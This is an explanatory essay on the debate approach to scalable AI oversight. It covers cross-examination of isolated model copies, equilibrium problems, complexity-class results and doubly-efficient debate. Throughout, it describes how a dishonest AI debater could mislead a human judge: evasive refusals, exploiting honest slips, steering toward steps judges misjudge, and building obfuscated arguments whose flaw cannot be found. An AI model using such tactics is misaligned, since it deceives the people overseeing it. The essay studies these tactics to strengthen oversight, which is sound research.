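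A copy might refuse to choose, or say that neither meaning is right. Barnes and colleagues hope that the honest debater can then rephrase the question and, if the copy still won't answer, quote its replies to show the judge that the copy is being evasive. They also argue that a debater whose copy would not say whether a claim is true cannot easily rely on that claim later, because the opponent can quote the refusal.

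But honest debaters sometimes have to refuse a question too. Barnes told Filan that the answer to "Am I sitting still?" depends on the frame of reference, so a physicist could reasonably decline to say yes or no. Her other example was "The king of France is bald", which isn't clearly true or false because France has no king. A judge who doesn't know the subject may be unable to tell a justified refusal from an evasion. Evasion could also help a dishonest debater force a draw. Barnes said she was as worried about draws as about dishonest wins, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless.

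A dishonest debater could instead settle on one false story and keep to it. In the story of Susanna, Daniel exposed the two elders because they named different trees. Two copies of the same AI system, however, might well give the same false answer, since they run the same program from the same starting point. Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence that a story is true. But the copies cannot change the story to suit an attack they don't know about.

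Barnes and colleagues accept that a debater may lie consistently. They argue that if the debater's story doesn't change, its flaw stays in one place, and the honest debater can steer the debate there. This works only if the honest debater can find the flaw. It may know that the conclusion of a long argument is false without knowing which step is wrong, and asking what the words mean won't necessarily help.

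They also assume that the honest debater can predict its opponent's answers, because both debaters are copies of the same model. One reader objected that copies need not know each other's thoughts. If two copies raced to solve separate puzzles, each would learn little about the other's. Someone replied that the debaters could share activations, the intermediate results a model computes while processing text. One model would do most of the processing for both sides and then produce a separate response for each. The person who replied admitted that such details were uncertain.

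Predicting the opponent hardly matters for a phrase like "between 5 and 10", because the honest debater can ask and read the answer. It matters more in a long argument with dozens of ambiguous phrases, where the debater has to work out which ones its opponent will exploit. Two systems from different companies would not share activations, so each would have to guess.

The judge can also miss a contradiction. "Greater than 5" and "at least 5" plainly conflict, and anyone can tell that two copies agree if one answers "dog" and the other "canine", an example from another reader of Barnes and colleagues' write-up. But in quantum physics, a layperson may not know whether two differently worded answers disagree. The honest debater can explain, but then the judge is again weighing one debater's word against the other's. Even if the judge sees the conflict, the dishonest debater can say that it doesn't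 matter to the question.

Barnes and colleagues used the word "hand-wavy" for their extension of this argument to concepts that a single question cannot clear up. They also wrote that "it seems possible that there's a dishonest strategy that breaks it". They reported that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but gave no figures for how much it helped.

The team then looked for people who might find flaws in the rules. In August 2020, Barnes posted *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, which invited people who were very good at argument and deception to play the dishonest side. They would face trained honest debaters. The team offered the honest debaters $30 an hour and wanted them for at least five hours a week over two months or more. Judges would have five minutes to decide the final round. Barnes expected the honest debater to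 win if they understood why their answer was good and had practised a little, which is a weaker claim than that anyone who tells the truth will win.

### When an honest debater slips

The dishonest debater can use cross-examination too. Suppose each copy of an honest debater independently misreads the question or words its answer badly 5% of the time. The chance that all ten copies answer correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the dishonest debater would get at least one bad answer about 40% of the time. With an error rate of 1%, this would still happen about 10% of the time.

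A debater could lose over such a slip because the rules let the questioner choose which answer to show. Under the rules, the judge should also assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, and should rule against a debater if there is compelling evidence that it lied or misled. A judge who sees the one bad answer but not the nine good ones could easily mistake a slip for a lie.

Showing the judge all ten answers would reduce the problem. Suppose the judge counted a contradiction only if at least three of the ten answers disagreed with the rest. An honest debater with a 5% error rate would fail this test about 1% of the time, and a dishonest debater that chose between two meanings at random would fail about 89% of the time. A dishonest debater could pass more often by giving one answer nine times out of ten, but it would then have largely committed to that answer, and the honest debater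 could attack the step that the answer makes false.

This calculation assumes that slips are independent, but a confusing question might make most copies slip, and a dishonest debater would look for such questions. A reader of the write-up raised a similar worry about questions so obscure that honest copies would probably give different answers. The judge could discount these disagreements as irrelevant, but only if they understood the subject well enough to recognise them.

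The usual reply is that penalising inconsistency still favours honesty on average. An honest debater and its copies can report the belief they share, while a dishonest debater and its copies must each work out alone what the false story implies for every new question, and reach the same answer. If contradictions lose debates, training should make honest answers more common. This reply is reasonable when the honest debater has a settled belief about the question, but honesty is less of an advantage when the debater is unsure, because an uncertain model may give varying answers without intending to deceive.

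If the penalty for contradictions is too small, a dishonest debater can contradict itself a few times and still win on its main argument. If any contradiction decides the debate, both sides may spend their time looking for trivial inconsistencies.

Another difficulty arises early in training, when both debaters may be somewhat dishonest. Barnes and colleagues feared that a judge who rewarded only perfect honesty would give neither debater a reason to become slightly more honest. A reader replied that the debater who lied more blatantly would usually get caught first, so even a small improvement in honesty would help a debater win. The reader added that this depends on how judges treat a debater who is right about an irrelevant detail.

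### The comparison with court

The 2020 write-up uses the term "cross-examination" but offers no legal reasoning and does not discuss court procedure or research on witnesses. Its acknowledgements say that a conversation with Chelsea Voss inspired the idea. Barnes told Filan that when she could not make written commitments work, Christiano mentioned the problem to Voss, who had once worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. Voss suggested asking a version of the debater that lacked the later knowledge.

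The comparison with court is still useful for finding gaps in the rules:

| | American courts | 2020 debate rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Usually a witness, while lawyers argue the case | The debater that is arguing the case |
| Separation | Witnesses wait outside, but parties may stay | Copies know nothing written after the text in question |
| Subject | What the witness said on direct examination, and credibility | A particular earlier claim, objection or answer |
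| Refusing to answer | Risks a fine or jail unless the witness has a privilege | Gives the opponent a refusal to quote |
| What the judge or jury hears | All the questions and answers in court | What the questioner chooses to show |
| Repairing an answer | Redirect examination | No separate turn, though the debater can object to the other side's argument |
| Punishment for lying | Possible prosecution for perjury | Loss of the debate |

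The debate rules are stricter about separation than court rules because they have no exemption for parties. A court also cannot ask the same question of ten copies of a witness, none of whom know that the question has been asked before.

Courts protect the person answering more than the debate rules do. The debate rules let a questioner search privately through ten answers for the worst one, and give the other side no turn set aside for explaining it. In Fluet and Lanzi's examples, redirect examination restored most or all of the accuracy lost through cross-examination. Their model concerns hidden evidence rather than ambiguous words, so the result may not carry over to debate, but it is a reason to test debate rules that let the debater explain a damaging answer.

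Some questions that lawyers traditionally ask witnesses, such as whether they had a clear view or have a grudge against the defendant, would be of little use here. The debaters are usually presenting arguments, not describing something they saw, and the judge already knows that both want to win.

The 2020 rules also give the judge no way to ask questions. Geoffrey Irving, who was a researcher on the team and co-wrote the 2018 proposal, later came to think this was a mistake. He told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that people need to ask for clarification and say what they currently think, in case they have misunderstood. A debater who learns that the judge is confused can change its explanation before the verdict. Filan suggested that knowing more about the judge could also help a debater manipulate them. Irving thought the benefits were greater, and said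 he would not feel safe relying on a malicious debater knowing little about the judge.

The term "cross-examination" has since acquired another meaning. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), which studies how little of a debate transcript a judge needs to inspect, it means that one debater carries out a computation and the other checks a single step.

### Testing the rules with people

Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team needed substitutes to try out the rules. Barnes and colleagues describe two.

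The first is backtracking. If Alice asks Bob what he meant by an earlier phrase and his answer surprises her, the debate returns to the round in which he wrote it. Bob confirms what he means, and the two replay the debate from there, so Alice can choose her moves with his answer in mind. Once they finish without another surprise, each could predict every answer they wanted to use, so the result is the same as if both had committed to their meanings from the start.

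Backtracking requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep claiming to be surprised and the debate would never end. Even with honest players it could take a very long time, so they need to tell each other beforehand what they mean. Barnes and colleagues accepted this reliance on good faith because they only wanted people to imitate a situation that AI systems could create directly. But backtracking also limits what a trial can show, because it gives the honest debater accurate knowledge of the opponent's answers. Whether an AI debater would have that knowledge is an open question about the method.

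The other substitute uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. Both debaters can write notes about what they mean, which their opponent sees but the judge does not. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed a meaning to suit the later debate, she can challenge his answer:

1. Bob's partner reads the debate and the notes only up to the text that Alice asked about, and answers the same question.
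2. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, without being told who wrote which.
3. If Alice's partner correctly picks out the answer from Bob's partner, Alice's team wins.

If Bob has kept to his original meaning, the two answers should look alike, and Alice's partner will have to guess. If he has changed it, his answer should fit the later debate suspiciously well. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version when they published it.

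Readers soon found problems. Alice's partner can guess correctly half the time even if the answers are indistinguishable, so a dishonest team that expects to persuade the judge only 20% of the time can raise its chance of winning to 50% by making a groundless challenge. One reader called this a fatal flaw and said that a groundless challenge should almost never succeed. The rules also didn't say what happens if the guess is wrong or the answers are identical. If a wrong guess did not end the debate, Alice's partner would return knowing everything that had happened, so a team might challenge just to share information. If each debate allowed only one challenge, the dishonest team could use it early to keep the honest team from using it later.

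A reader suggested replacing the guess with a yes-or-no question. Bob and his partner would both answer, and Alice's team would win if their answers differed. Another reader pointed out that Bob and his partner could agree to always say yes. The first reader replied that Alice could then word her question so that a yes helped her argument. Yes-or-no questions would also miss some kinds of cheating. In a game of guessing a secret word, for example, a player can switch to a different word that fits all the answers so far, and a single yes-or-no answer might not expose the switch.

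Another objection was that Bob's partner might predict how the debate would go and give whatever answer Bob would later need. A capable AI copy might likewise guess which step the opponent is likely to attack and answer accordingly, without seeing the later debate. The honest debater can reduce this risk by choosing the attack after reading the answer, as in the primes example.

By the end of 2020, the team had a simpler arrangement without the guessing. When a debater is asked about an earlier statement, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that statement answers. This gives debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they mean as they go.

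### Whether the game has a stable solution

Barnes and colleagues also worried that cross-examination might make training unstable. A dishonest debater needs its isolated copies to give the same answer, because a contradiction would expose the dishonesty. It also needs to keep its opponent from predicting that answer and preparing the right attack. But the opponent is another copy of the same model, so the debater has to be predictable to some copies of itself but not to another.

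They suspected that the game has no equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no side can do better by changing only its own. Their example is rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another. A team loses if its two members make different moves, and they can't agree on a move without the other team knowing it.

Suppose a team whose members make different moves loses to a team whose members make the same move. If a team settles on rock, the other team will know and play paper. If its two members choose at random instead, they make the same move only a third of the time. Against a team that always plays rock, they lose an average of seven times out of nine, win once and draw once. But a team that always plays rock loses every time to one that always plays paper, which in turn loses to one that always plays scissors.

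No mixture avoids this problem. Suppose a team faces three opponents, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. When the team's members agree on a move, its wins and losses against the three cancel out, but when they disagree, it loses to all three. A team whose members sometimes disagree therefore loses more often than it wins against at least one of these opponents. If the members never disagree, the team has to play the same move every time, which an opponent can beat.

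This reasoning treats each team as a single player, which fits training better than treating all four copies as independent. If each copy chose its own strategy, all four playing at random would be an equilibrium, because no copy could do better by changing alone. But training adjusts the model all the copies share, so teammates can change together.

Game theorists call similar problems team zero-sum games. In *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) describe them as contests in which each side has several players who share a goal but cannot coordinate perfectly. They contrast these with two-player zero-sum games, whose equilibria have a convenient mathematical description.

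Without an equilibrium, a dishonest debater in AI training could keep switching strategies, and rules that stop one trick might not work against the next. An honest debater has less reason to switch, because it loses nothing if its opponent can predict a true answer. If honesty beat every dishonest strategy more than half the time, two honest debaters would be in equilibrium, since neither could gain by starting to lie. Whether honesty has that advantage depends on what the debaters can work out and what the judge can recognise.

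## What isolated copies add in theory

Barnes and colleagues also argue that, in an idealised model of debate, cross-examination extends what a judge can settle from the class of problems known as PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP.

A complexity class groups problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A problem here means a family of yes-or-no questions of every length, such as "Is this number prime?" The length of the question is n.

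### From P to NEXP

The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, which an ordinary computer can run in a fraction of a second. An exponential number of steps, such as 2ⁿ, is about 10³⁰ for the same n and would take the fastest supercomputers tens of thousands of years.

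NP contains the problems whose yes answers have a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. For example, checking a finished sudoku is quick, even though filling in a large one can take a lot of work.

PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Counting the primes with up to n binary digits is in PSPACE, because a program can test the numbers one at a time and store only the current number and the count so far.

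NEXP resembles NP, except that the proof can be exponentially long. Suppose someone has several types of square tile with a colour on each edge, and asks whether copies of them can cover a 2ⁿ by 2ⁿ board so that touching edges always match. The question is short because it lists only the tile types and the size of the board. But the proof of a yes answer is a complete layout, which for n = 100 contains 2²⁰⁰ tiles, too many for any judge to read.

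EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, contains PSPACE and is contained in NEXP. Mathematicians have proved that NEXP is larger than NP. The theoretical gain from cross-examination depends on NEXP also being larger than PSPACE, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

In the model, the judge is replaced by a verifier, a procedure that reads the transcript and names a winner in polynomial time. The debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) says that an oversight method reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, a person limited to polynomial time can choose a strategy under which an optimally trained system always answers correctly. The person may be unable to confirm the answer, and trusts it only because they know the system is optimal. Hubinger notes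 that debate reaches only NP if one counts just the answers the person could verify.

### How far plain debate goes

A verifier that answers alone can handle the problems in P. If a single debater gives it a proof to check, it can handle NP. With two debaters, Alice has a winning case if she can make an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on, until the verifier H accepts:

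∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each extra turn lets debate settle harder problems. Irving and colleagues use a standard theorem to show that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE.

Their example of a long simulation shows how such a short debate can do this. Suppose a program runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Alice states what its memory contains at the halfway point and at the end. If her final result is false, at least one half of the run contains a mistake, and Bob names a half that does. Alice then gives the memory at the middle of that half, and Bob chooses again. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the verifier can check.

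Alice has to write out the program's entire memory at every midpoint, so this works only if the memory is small enough for the verifier to read, as it is for PSPACE computations.

Plain debate cannot settle any problem outside PSPACE. As Barnes and colleagues explain in a footnote, a computer can work out which side would win by searching through all possible debates, backtracking each time it reaches the end of one. The search takes a very long time, but it only has to store about one transcript at a time. A transcript short enough for the judge to read fits in polynomial memory, so the search needs only polynomial memory too.

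### A state too long to write down

Barnes and colleagues show what happens beyond this limit using a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Their machine runs for 2ⁿ steps, and its state, which includes everything on the tape, is longer than the whole debate transcript. The dishonest debater can therefore only describe each state loosely.

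In the first round, the honest debater can still find the false half. One midpoint state follows from the true starting state, and Barnes and colleagues suppose that one other leads to the false final state. The two differ in at least one bit (a 0 or 1), so the honest debater asks for that bit and attacks whichever half the answer makes false. A round or two later, the descriptions of the start, midpoint and end are all vague. There may be exponentially many readings of the midpoint that fit the start and exponentially many that fit the end, but none that fits both. The honest debater then cannot ask enough questions in the transcript to find out which half is wrong.

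A made-up machine with four cells illustrates the trick. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if it differed from its left-hand neighbour and 0 if the two matched. The first cell has no left-hand neighbour and never changes. The dishonest debater claims that the fourth cell contains 1 after four steps, when it contains 0.

| Step | True cells | Cells in the false account |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
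| 1 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 1 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 |

The false account breaks the rule at step 3, where the fourth cell should be 1. A dishonest debater who has not committed to this account can say the cell is 1 if the opponent attacks step 3, and 0 if the opponent attacks step 4. Each answer makes the step under attack look correct, as the two senses of "displacement" did in the iceberg debate.

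With four cells, the opponent could insist on seeing every row, but that is impossible with 2¹⁰⁰ cells. The debaters could instead trace one cell back to the start, but this would take as many rounds as the machine has steps.

### Asking a copy for a single bit

An isolated copy doesn't have to describe a whole state. It can answer a question such as "What is in the fourth cell after step 3?", and it has no information about whether the attack will fall on step 3 or step 4. Barnes and colleagues' argument then runs as follows:

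1. The copies, restored to the start of the debate, have an answer to every question of this kind. Together the answers form a complete table of the computation, though nobody writes it down.
2. The honest debater can predict the answers, so it knows what the table contains.
3. A table that starts correctly and ends with a false result must break the machine's rule somewhere. At each halving, the honest debater chooses a half that contains a broken step.
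4. The debate narrows to one step, which involves only a few bits, so the verifier can read them.
5. If the dishonest debater repeats the bits in the table, the verifier sees that the step is wrong. If it changes a bit, the honest debater asks copies from the start of the debate for that bit and quotes the original answer against it.

In the four-cell example, the copies give 1 and 0 for the third and fourth cells after step 2, and 0 for the fourth cell after step 3. Exactly one of the first two answers is 1, so the last answer should have been 1. The verifier can detect this error without looking at any other row.

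The copies need not be perfectly consistent. If each copy gives the answer in the table more than half the time, the chance that all ten copies fail to give it is less than (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The honest debater therefore gets the quotation it needs more than 99.9% of the time.

The machine in this example is deterministic, so the argument shows only that debate can reach EXP. Reaching NEXP requires the copies to answer questions about the exponentially long proof as well. In the tile problem, the debater who says that a layout exists must choose one, and its copies report which tile lies on any given square. If no valid layout exists, every layout has a mismatch, and the opponent can quote the answers for the two squares where it occurs. If valid layouts exist, honest copies must all choose the same one. They can do this without communicating by following a fixed rule, such as taking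 the first valid layout in alphabetical order.

A debater might try to escape by having its copies answer at random. The write-up's main text covers only copies that give one particular answer to each question more than half the time, and refers readers to a separate proof. One reader found that proof hard to follow and asked for a version in standard terms. When the answer must be 0 or 1, the only remaining case is that each comes up exactly half the time. The honest debater can then put either answer in its table and will still obtain it from ten copies with the same probability as before.

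The resulting table may be a patchwork that no single copy described. Suppose half the copies describe one false layout and half describe another. The most common answer for each cell gives a third layout, but it also contains a mismatch, because every layout does when the claim is false. The verifier can treat a refusal to answer as a loss, since a debater with unlimited computing power can always say what is in a cell. The same rule would be unfair to a physicist asked an ill-defined question.

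Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, places plain debate in PSPACE and debate with cross-examination in NEXP. Several rival oversight proposals reach EXP. The HCH in the title is a scheme in which a simulated person consults copies of themselves.

### Provers who agree on a story beforehand

Complexity theorists had shown much earlier that separating sources can greatly help a weak verifier. In 1988, Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced multi-prover interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions several powerful provers who all try to convince it that a statement is true. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions begin. If the statement is true, honest provers must always convince the verifier. If it is false, the verifier must reject it with probability at least two-thirds, whatever the provers do.

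Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that two such provers are enough for every problem in NEXP. A single prover is enough only for problems in PSPACE, because it receives all the questions and can adapt each answer to the earlier ones.

The tile problem shows how a verifier can catch lying provers even if they agreed on their answers beforehand. On a 10-by-10 board, the verifier picks two touching squares at random. It asks the first prover which tiles lie on both squares and the second prover which tile lies on one of them. The verifier rejects if the touching edges don't match or if the provers name different tiles for the shared square.

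The second prover doesn't know which neighbour the first was asked about, so it can do no better than prepare one tile for each square. These tiles form a layout, which must contain a mismatch if no valid layout exists. When the verifier picks the mismatched pair, the first prover must either admit the mismatch or change a tile. If it changes one, there is at least a 50% chance that the second prover was asked about that square. The provers could choose among several layouts at random beforehand, but each of those would also have a mismatch.

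A 10-by-10 board has 180 touching pairs, so each round has at least a 1 in 360 chance of catching the provers. After 2,500 rounds, the chance that they have not been caught is below 0.1%.

On a board with 2¹⁰⁰ tiles along each side, random pairs would almost never include the mismatch. Babai, Fortnow and Lund solved this problem by asking the provers about a much longer, redundant version of the proof, built from polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a small share of points, so a single error in the original changes most of the longer version, and a few random questions are likely to reveal it.

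In a debate, the honest debater knows where the mismatch is and can ask about those two squares, so the proof doesn't need the redundant version. This is important for human judges because the polynomial method needs a formula for the verifier's rule, which it then evaluates at numbers other than 0 and 1. That works for a rule about coloured tiles but not for a human-judgement oracle, the black box that answers questions as a human judge would, because a person can't say whether a sentence would be fair if one of its letters were the number 17.

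*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the one-prover result fails for this reason once the verifier relies on black-box human judgements. The 1991 result has the same weakness, but competing debaters avoid it because their method doesn't need the formula.

A similar jump appears in the study of games. *Constraint Logic*, a framework for classifying games by difficulty, lists two-player games of limited length under PSPACE and team games with hidden information under NEXP (also called NEXPTIME). In these team games, as in cross-examination, players on the same side may know different things. Lecture notes by Demaine and Heroor (2014), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, also place team games with a limited number of moves in NEXP.

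### What independence between copies means

Copies of an AI system have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. They resemble provers who have agreed on everything in advance, which the 1991 proof allows. The copies can reason alike and give identical answers, but the answer to one question must not depend on the other questions asked or on anything that happens later in the debate.

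Statisticians use "independent" in a stronger sense, where one person's mistake makes another person no more or less likely to make it. Copies of one model are not independent in that sense, but cross-examination doesn't require them to be, because the opponent can still attack a false answer they all share.

The wording of a question can also reveal which step is under attack. A copy can tell from "Which value in the fourth cell makes step 4 correct?" but not from "What is in the fourth cell after step 3?" The honest debater therefore has to use wording that would fit an attack on either step, which is easy for cells on a tape and harder for a phrase like "the iceberg's displacement".

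Secrets shared by the copies are a more serious problem. Suppose that before the debate, the dishonest debater randomly picks one of a vast number of false layouts, each with its mismatch in a different place, and the saved copies all have access to that choice. The copies will answer consistently, but if the opponent can't see the choice, then for some sets of tiles no manageable number of questions would find the mismatch. Babai, Fortnow and Lund's provers gain nothing by sharing such secrets, because their redundant proof makes an error visible almost everywhere. Cross-examination lacks this protection, so the opponent needs access to everything the copies can access, including any private notes they have saved.

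### What the argument assumes

The argument relies on unlimited computing power when the honest debater searches for the broken step. The debater can't question copies about every cell of an exponentially large table of answers, so it has to predict the table and then search it for a mistake. With unlimited power and the same weights as its opponent, it could run the opponent on every possible question, but a real model could not. The honest debater needs these predictions only when it has to refute a false claim, because when it defends a true one, its own table contains no mistakes.

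Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates that require far less computation from the honest side. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open problem whether cross-examination can be added to a more recent protocol for debaters with limited computing power.

The argument also assumes optimal play, although Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game has no equilibrium. The assumption is compatible with their suspicion, because the argument is only that an opponent who can predict a given way of lying can beat it.

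One reader of Hubinger's post doubted that such results apply to real systems. The reader argued that optimal play in these schemes would solve problems outside P, which no physical machine can do, and that a guarantee about optimal play therefore does not cover any system a company could build.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that trained models will not be literally optimal, but that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful. He said he trusts a learning algorithm more if it provably reaches the best policy under ideal conditions, even though nobody can achieve those conditions.

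He also rejected the literal reading of the model, in which people can solve every problem in P and nothing harder. A person can solve a small puzzle from a family that is hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the length of the question, while a human judge has a fixed amount of time and attention. The NEXP result, like Irving and colleagues' result for plain debate, is best read as an analogy. It identifies an obstacle in plain debate that isolated copies can remove, but doesn't predict how many more questions real debates would settle.

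Finally, the verifier must judge the last small step correctly. It has to notice that two tiles don't match, or that a debater has answered the same question with both 0 and 1. A human judge may instead have to assess a short claim about the displacement of an iceberg. A debater who knows which short claims people reliably get wrong can build its false table so that the broken step is one of them.

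## Debaters with limited computing power

The argument that cross-examination reaches NEXP relies on debaters having unlimited computing power. Real systems have limits, and by the end of 2020 the OpenAI team had found that a dishonest debater could exploit them. Barnes and Christiano named the trick the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion with a flaw that neither debater can find with a reasonable amount of computation.

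Imagine that an inventor presents plans for a machine with 1,000 parts that is supposed to produce more energy than it consumes. A physicist knows from the conservation of energy that the machine can't work. But she might need weeks to find the part that won't behave as the plans describe, and the inventor may not know which part it is either. The physicist would lose under the 2020 rules, because Barnes and colleagues had the judge assume that an argument was correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

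The opposite assumption would be no better. Honest arguments about hard questions can also be long, and a dishonest debater could insist that one of the thousand steps must be wrong without saying which. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who thinks a flaw is very unlikely, and another who is sure there is one. Checking a step would rarely help the judge distinguish the two cases, because almost every step is correct even when the argument is dishonest.

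### How to build an argument nobody can check

In Barnes and Christiano's method, the dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that would probably be true if its answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It asserts both this claim and that the claim implies its answer, then defends each assertion by the same method.

They illustrate the recipe with formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts:

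1. A
2. A ⇒ F

The arrow means "if A, then F", which is false only when A is true and F is false. Because F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false. It is the second if A is true and the first if A is false, but neither debater knows which.

To defend A, the debater picks another statement B that is equally likely to be true or false, and asserts B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. It defends A ⇒ F in the same way with a third statement, C. Exactly one of these four assertions is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each further level doubles the number of assertions. After ten levels there are 1,024, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of picking the false one.

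Another example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows the number is a product of smaller ones, and the honest debater can prove that the test works. The dishonest debater says the number has no factors, because it has none below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't reliably tell which, since a debater who could would also be able to find the factors.

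Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that following the proof is easy and finding the factors is very hard, so failing to find a mistake in the proof means much more than failing to find the factors. They were more worried about physics because, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, including the iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. There was no easy way to find the flaw other than going through every claim.

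The honest arguments had a similar form. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' probabilities for the claims at the ends of the branches differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect.

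Small differences like these also make debates hard to score. If the honest probability of a claim is 98% and the dishonest debater gives 99.99%, the dishonest debater will look better 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities instead of counting wins. That removes the reward for overconfidence, but someone still has to find out whether the claim is true.

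The evidence that these arguments are hard to expose is limited because it comes from the team that wrote them. When a reader asked whether the team had shown the transcripts to other experts, they replied "not systematically". The same reader noticed that in the ball example, the honest debater had doubted every part of the argument equally, as if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

The reader suggested holding a separate debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. This would work if the honest debater could explain its suspicion. But an expert may only be able to say that they have solved many such problems and that this approach feels messy. Debate is poorly suited to this kind of knowledge, because it comes from seeing patterns in many cases rather than from steps a judge could follow.

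### Why questioning copies does not find the flaw

Cross-examination makes a debater settle on one meaning before it learns which step is under attack. But an obfuscated argument can be unambiguous from the start. Every isolated copy of the debater can give the same definitions of A and B and the same account of how they support F. The honest debater then has the complete and consistent argument that cross-examination is meant to produce, but still can't find the false step.

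Similarly, two surveyors who trusted the same faulty map would give matching answers in separate rooms, and no question about what they meant would reveal the error. Isolation exposes a debater that is adjusting its story, but it can't extract information the debater doesn't have.

Copies could still help a little. A copy that has forgotten the whole debate might agree that no machine can produce more energy than it consumes, and the physicist could quote this against the inventor. But under the 2020 rules, a copy still knows which answer it is defending, so one trained to win would probably defend the machine.

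Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with that power. This corresponds to the complexity class MA, which is like NP except that the proof-checking procedure may use random numbers and has a small chance of error. MA is far more limited than PSPACE and NEXP, the classes that debate could reach in the earlier results.

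They expected this limit to matter in practice. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. They may rely on concepts that took years to learn, and replacing those concepts with simpler ones can make the argument enormously longer.

One reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole argument in advance, in language the judge understands, and then quote from each other's text. Barnes and Christiano's side agreed that this would work for arguments short enough to write down, and added that it was close to how debate would probably run in practice.

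### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed a mathematical model of this kind of debate in 2023. They considered questions that people could settle by following a long procedure, and asked how much of the procedure a person has to check if two AI systems argue about the rest.

One motivating example is a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Suppose the procedure for checking a summary of the contract is to read each of 10,000 clauses, ask a person whether it creates an obligation that the summary leaves out, and keep a running count of these omissions. The summary passes if the final count is zero. Paying experts to do this for every contract would be far too expensive.

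In the model, both debaters know the procedure and can predict how people would answer its questions. The verifier can put questions to people, in the form of the human-judgement oracle. Debater A claims that the procedure gives the answer yes, and debater B disputes it. A protocol is doubly efficient if it meets two conditions:

1. The honest debater can win with not much more work than it takes to carry out the procedure, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.
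2. The verifier does much less work than that and asks people only a few questions, ideally a fixed number however long the procedure is.

Obfuscated arguments fail here because a dishonest debater can't choose how to break down the question. It has to report the result of each step in a procedure that both sides know, so the honest debater can run the same steps and find where the report is wrong.

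Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow A to come up with the argument itself, which is then checked step by step. A can write any argument short enough for people to check in full if they had the time. MA describes problems of this kind. Doubly-efficient debate therefore stays within the limit that Barnes and Christiano identified, but it makes oversight there much less work.

In this work, both the verifier and the debaters can cross-examine isolated copies. Developers could get these copies by querying one language model repeatedly with the earlier messages removed. The verifier can also read selected parts of the transcript instead of all of it.

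Suppose the procedure has T steps, uses S symbols of memory, and asks people questions of up to l symbols. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the following results for people who always give the same answer to the same question, where "about" leaves out constant factors:

| | Without cross-examination | With cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's work | About T log T | About T log T |
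| Verifier's work | About S log T | About l log T |
| Questions put to people | A fixed number | A fixed number |

With a million steps, log T is about 20. If the procedure uses 100,000 symbols of memory and its questions are at most 1,000 symbols long, the verifier's work falls from about 2 million units to about 20,000.

The difference comes from what the verifier has to read. Without cross-examination, the debaters repeatedly halve the computation, as in the 2018 proposal, and the verifier checks a full copy of the memory at each halving. With cross-examination, the protocol is much simpler:

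1. A writes out the result of every step.
2. B names one step that it says is wrong, and the earlier results on which that step depends.
3. The verifier reads only those results and checks the step, asking a person if the step calls for human judgement.
4. If the step is correct, A wins. Otherwise B wins.

In the contract example, A writes down 10,000 judgements and the running count after each. If A falsely clears clause 6,214, B names it, and one person reads that clause. If A judges every clause correctly but miscounts, B names the line with the wrong count, and the verifier can check it without a person. If A is honest, B's challenge will fail because any step B names will turn out to be correct.

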